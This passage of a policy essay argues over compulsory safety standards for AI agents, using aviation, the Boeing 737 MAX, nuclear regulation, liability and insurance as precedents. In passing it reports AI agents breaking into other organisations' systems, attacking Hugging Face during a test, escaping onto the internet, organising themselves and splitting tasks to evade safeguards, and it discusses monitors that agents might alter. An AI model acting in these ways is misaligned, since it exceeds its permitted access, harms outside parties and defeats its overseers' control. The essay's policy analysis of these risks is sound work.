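The argument concerns only dangerous systems, so someone could accept it and still leave email assistants unregulated.

### Whether agents can do that much harm

Compulsory standards are easiest to justify for agents that control something already dangerous. People can accept that agents running an electricity grid could cause a deadly blackout without accepting any theory about AI.

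For general-purpose agents, the evidence consists of incidents and forecasts. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) lists several incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had accidentally got onto the internet and exploited a security flaw at another company. In September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' computers without permission during cybersecurity tests. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within six to twelve months agents could be able to take over the entire internet and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

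Severe harm from agents is still mostly a prediction, since these incidents were break-ins, not deaths, and Amodei's figure is a forecast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. They also warn that licensing would leave a few companies in control of AI, and that those companies' failures would affect everyone.

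Aviation and nuclear power offer different precedents for when to regulate a predicted harm. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website by a member of a European standards group, repeats the saying that aviation laws "were written in blood" and urges governments not to handle AI the same way. With nuclear power, physicists could already explain how a reactor might release radioactive material, and the US Congress did not wait for that to happen. It required licences for civilian reactors from 1954, three years before the country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened.

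Under the nuclear precedent, a prediction can justify regulation if experts largely agree on how the harm would happen. They agree on how blackouts would happen, but not on whether agents could take over the internet, although the agents that organised themselves in July 2026 make that idea harder to dismiss.

### Proof before use, and who wants it

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's framework for managing severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its model launches. He resigned, and gave his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI practises what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards in response. According to Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian-language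 report on the essay (2026), Robinson objects that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the systems become more powerful.

Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

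However, The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson blames OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. He is not mainly asking for a new law. His experience supports the view that developers should prove safety first, but it is weaker evidence on whether governments should force them to.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, wrote in September 2026 that without assurance that aircraft were safe, neither passengers nor crew would board them, and civil aviation would never have grown. She thinks AI will need similar arrangements "in time to come". Most of the current measures she described are voluntary, including guides to responsible use and a toolkit that helps companies check their AI.

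The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) calls for legally binding standards now. It argues that competition pushes companies to cut corners on safety, whereas a legal standard would make them compete to meet it. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj describes AI companies as one another's hostages, because one company's recklessness puts pressure on the rest and one disaster could discredit them all. He wants them to regulate themselves, as the nuclear industry did, but still considers government regulation essential.

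The main difficulty with demanding proof before use is that some of the evidence comes only from use. No laboratory, for example, contains all the agents that a personal assistant will meet on the public web. Cox (2024) adds in *AI-DAL* that strict design-stage requirements may not suit AI developers, who work by trying something, measuring it and changing it.

Aircraft makers also learn from use, but in stages. Test pilots fly a new aircraft before it carries passengers, and the maker gradually widens the range of speeds and altitudes at which it flies. A developer can iterate and still prove safety in advance if it shows, at each stage, that the worst likely failure would be tolerable. Unlike a test aircraft in empty airspace, an agent on the open web exposes strangers to risk from the first day. Its developer could start with reversible actions, such as making a booking with free cancellation.

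### What the Boeing 737 MAX shows about certificates

Compulsory approval could make people trust a system more than they should. If an authority certified agents one at a time, the group could still be dangerous even if every certificate were accurate. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) point out that agents that had seemed safe were able to carry out cyberattacks by dividing harmless-looking tasks among themselves.

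The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA does not have the staff to check every detail of an aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. During development, Boeing made MCAS, the automatic function that could push the aircraft's nose down, about four times as powerful as first planned, and some of the FAA staff who needed to know about this change did not learn of it. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. In both crashes, the crews were dealing with several alarms at once and could not regain control.

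A committee of the US House of Representatives found that the arrangement created conflicts of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did this work for the FAA reported undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the function. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

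An authority for AI would face even more pressure to delegate. Most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them, and the evidence can run to millions of pages. Even the outside investigators at OpenAI depended on one of the company's own models to read the agents' transcripts.

The crashes show that a badly run approval process can miss a fatal flaw, but not that aircraft would be safer without an approval process. Cox cites industry figures of 0.80 accidents per million flights in 2023 and credits certification, standard procedures and a strong safety culture, though nobody can say how much each contributed. Regulation also gave authorities the power to act once the pattern was clear, and they grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days of the second crash.

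In 2020 Congress limited delegation by requiring the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before letting the manufacturer approve a critical design feature. An AI authority could likewise delegate routine tests but check for itself the few claims on which everything else depends, such as the claim that agents cannot alter their monitor.

Fixed standards and safety cases also carry different risks of false confidence. John Rushby, in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), notes that engineers can tailor a safety case to one system, which may give stronger assurance at lower cost. But a standard reflects the experience of many people, and the people writing a single safety case lack that support, especially when the technology is new. For agents, a regulator might therefore set some requirements for everyone, such as tamper-proof logs, and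 leave the rest to the safety case.

### If the methods do not fit

The premise about methods contains two claims that justify different laws. If safety engineering can show that a system's risk is acceptable, a government can reasonably require approval before use. If the methods only improve on present practice, the government can require hazard analyses, independent monitors and incident records. In that case, requiring a test of acceptable risk would amount to a ban, because no developer could honestly pass it.

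People who agree that the methods fall short disagree about whether the standards should be compulsory. Cox thinks it may be unrealistic at present to impose safety-critical software standards on AI in general. Vague rules would be impossible to enforce, because a regulator that didn't say exactly what documents it wanted would have no way to measure compliance. Very specific rules would soon be out of date.

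*Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, which dates from the time of GPT-4, draws the stricter conclusion that developers should not build more advanced models until people can predict from a model's internal state what it will do, limit how badly it can fail, and reliably shut it down or change its aims. Carmakers grade a fault by how severe its effects could be, how likely it is to lead to an accident, and how easily a driver could avoid one. The article argues that nobody can grade a language model's faults this way, because nobody knows all its capabilities and engineers cannot divide it into parts to examine separately. It compares such a model to an unknown virus, which biologists handle in the most secure laboratories until they know how dangerous it is.

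The right response to a poor method of proof depends on the system. If a group of agents schedules meetings, the poor method is a reason not to demand proof, since people can tolerate the mistakes. For agents that would shut down reactors, it is a reason to keep them out, because a working alternative exists and a mistake could be irreversible. Existing policies already take a similar approach. EASA would limit how critical an AI function in aviation may be, and Khlaaf would hold AI to the standards of whatever sector it enters. The decision is hardest for systems that could do great harm but have no good substitute, where it depends on how much people would lose by waiting.

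Rules for the most capable agents would have to cover testing, at least by requiring proof that the agents cannot escape the test environment. Rules for dangerous viruses already apply inside the laboratory, whereas aircraft rules apply mainly before a product carries the public. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered them. Kierans and colleagues also warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight.

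### What assurance costs

Cox warns that safety-critical software may cost 20 to 30 times as much as ordinary software, and that expensive requirements introduced in haste could burden industry and encourage companies to game the system. For the figure she cites a journal paper by Zoughbi, Briand and Labiche (2010), *Modeling safety and airworthiness (RTCA DO-178B) information*, which presents a way to record safety information in software designs and does not measure costs. It mentions in passing that "some claim" a difference of 20 to 30 times, and cites a 2004 article by K. Nilsen in the trade publication *RTC Magazine*. Neither Cox's proposal nor the 2010 paper adds any data on the figure.

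Other estimates vary widely. Some people in the avionics industry put the extra cost of DO-178B, the predecessor of the current software standard, at 20 to 40%. Some projects spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, cites a study of the levels in IEC 61508 to question the belief that safety-critical software must be very expensive. These estimates compare different things. A careful company that adopts DO-178B may already do much of what the standard requires, whereas the figure of 20 to 30 times compares critical software with software that nobody's life depends on.

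Even the highest estimate need not apply to a whole system. Suppose the monitor and fallback make up 5% of the delivery agents' software and cost 25 times as much as ordinary software of the same size. If the other 95% costs the usual amount, the total is 0.95 + 0.05 × 25 = 2.2 times the ordinary cost. The saving depends on keeping the critical part small and separate, which is possible only if the monitor can keep the system safe whatever the agents do.

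Grading the requirements by the consequences of failure would limit the cost further. Cox proposes four such levels of assurance for AI, modelled on those in aviation. The top level covers physical harm and large-scale disruption, such as the collapse of a financial system, while the lowest covers inconvenience and minor costs. Unlike the aviation scale, hers counts economic and emotional harm. Developers would submit a certification plan and a record of how they met the requirements for their level. Her scheme concerns security, but it shows that someone can take the cost objection seriously and still favour compulsory standards.

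Nobody can calculate the gain from the standards with much confidence, because no record of accidents shows how much they would reduce the risk. If they cut the yearly chance of a $300 billion loss by one percentage point, they would save $3 billion a year on average, which could pay for a great deal of assurance. A cut of a hundredth of a percentage point would save $30 million. The case for compulsory standards is much stronger for agents on power grids, where utilities know roughly what a blackout costs and already pay to prevent one.

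### Delay, small firms and rivals abroad

People go without a new system's benefits while it awaits approval. The FAA usually takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months, so a model on the aviation timetable would be obsolete by the time it was approved.

Delaying approval can also lead to deaths. Suppose delivery agents would prevent 30 deaths a year across a country's hospitals, and approval takes 18 months. The delay would then lead to 45 deaths. If the assessment removes a 5% chance of a shared fault that would kill 1,000 people, it prevents 50 deaths on average, slightly more than the delay causes. If the chance was only 2%, it prevents 20 and does more harm than good. Approving the agents in stages would reduce the harm from delay, because hospitals could use them for low-risk deliveries while the assessment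 continued.

Fixed costs hurt small firms most. A €1 million assessment costs a company with €1 billion in annual sales 0.1% of those sales, but it costs a company with €2 million in sales half of them. Large companies might welcome a rule that keeps out competitors. Governments can reduce the problem by paying for shared test facilities and letting small firms reuse a monitor that an authority has already approved. The EU's AI Act gives small companies free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a system under an authority's supervision. These measures would not remove the disadvantage, and some firms would leave the market. That may be acceptable for software that controls dangerous equipment, just as few people mind that a two-person firm would struggle to build airliners.

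A country can regulate the use of a system wherever its maker is based, as countries do when they refuse entry to unsafe foreign aircraft. If hospitals may use only approved delivery agents, foreign and domestic makers face the same costs in that market. Domestic companies would still be at a disadvantage when they sell to countries without such rules, because foreign rivals may not follow them there. The rules also would not cover agents that act from abroad.

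Rules on use also do little about a race to develop more capable models, which is the Future of Life Institute's main concern. A government that slows its own developers cannot be sure other governments will do the same, and President Donald Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown. Teo thinks no country can deal with AI safety alone. International agreement therefore matters much more for rules on development than for rules on hospital or grid agents, which a single country can enforce at home.

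### What the law requires now

The United States has no general, formal requirement for government approval before an AI model is released. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any intention to require licences. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

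Aircraft makers can read certification requirements in advance, but the government would not disclose how its AI testing framework worked, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tests include groups of interacting agents, and developers cannot plan their evidence around published criteria. At the end of September, AI company leaders also signed a non-binding pledge with Trump to introduce more safety measures.

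*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three major proposals that members of Congress have put forward, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What is distinctive about it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
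| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

These powers apply to models and the companies that develop them. A regulator could test several copies of a model together, and the liability rule in the SAFE AI Act might cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But approving a model would not show whether the hospital's, the wholesaler's and the courier's agents are safe together, especially if they run on three different models. The MONITOR Act comes closest to requiring proof before use, but the requirement would apply to the model, and the developer may not know how the model will eventually be used.

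European law deals with interaction more directly. The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describe the code as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of multi-agent interaction. Its list of tendencies that may make a model dangerous includes collusion, conflict and poor coordination with other AI systems.

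A provider that follows the code must consider those tendencies, but it assesses its own model and does not need approval before release. It also cannot test its model with every agent that other companies will build. European standards bodies are due to write standards to replace the code by 2027, which gives them a chance to specify joint tests. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz also want registers of AI models, unique identifiers for AI systems and central reporting of incidents. They compare these to the equipment that broadcasts a ship's identity and course to nearby ships.

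### Liability and insurance

Governments could instead hold companies liable for the harm they cause and let them decide how to prevent it. Liability requires no list of approved methods, does not delay useful products, and gives companies a reason to look for hazards that a regulator has missed.

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force through negligence law. In 1932 an American court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though most tugboats lacked one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo at risk. By the same reasoning, a court could find a developer negligent for leaving out a cheap monitor, even if few competitors used one.

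Liability works best when a victim can identify who caused the harm. If a patient suffers because a medicine arrives after 14 hours, the wholesaler and the courier can both show that they met their deadlines. In an open setting, the victim might not know whose agent was involved. International nuclear agreements avoid such disputes by making a plant's operator liable whichever supplier was at fault. If the delivery companies appointed an operator for their whole system, that operator could be liable to patients in the same way, but nobody could accept that role for the open web.

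In early 2025, the EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and does not require victims to prove negligence. They must still show that a product was defective and caused the harm, which is difficult when every agent did what its maker specified.

The threat of paying damages also weakens when losses could exceed what a company owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs agents with a 1% yearly chance of causing a $300 billion loss. The expected loss to the public is $3 billion a year, but the company expects to pay at most $100 million, since it cannot lose more than it has. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the public $1.5 billion a year and the company only $50 million. If it cost $500 million a year, the company would not buy it if it looked only at its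 own finances.

Compulsory insurance could help by making the company pay a premium that reflects the risk. An insurer might also refuse cover to a developer without a monitor or a safety case, and so enforce standards without a new regulator. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and agents have a short record. Insurers also rely on accidents happening to different customers at different times. If thousands of customers use the same model, one faulty update could make all of them claim on the same day.

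The American nuclear industry ran into this limit from the start. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it, which is now about $16 billion per accident. The Japanese government puts the cost of Fukushima at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI companies a similar cap in return for certification, which would encourage rather than force them to document their safety work. The public would then bear any loss above the cap, so the certificate would have to be good evidence of safety. Developers would therefore have to prove safety before any accident, a problem that liability was supposed to avoid.

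Insurance and self-regulation have worked alongside public regulation in nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Their mutual insurer considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums, so the operator of a poorly run plant pays more. Bhardwaj wants this kind of mutual pressure among AI companies. Nuclear operators still need a licence from the NRC, which can shut a plant down even if its owner and its insurer are willing to take the risk.
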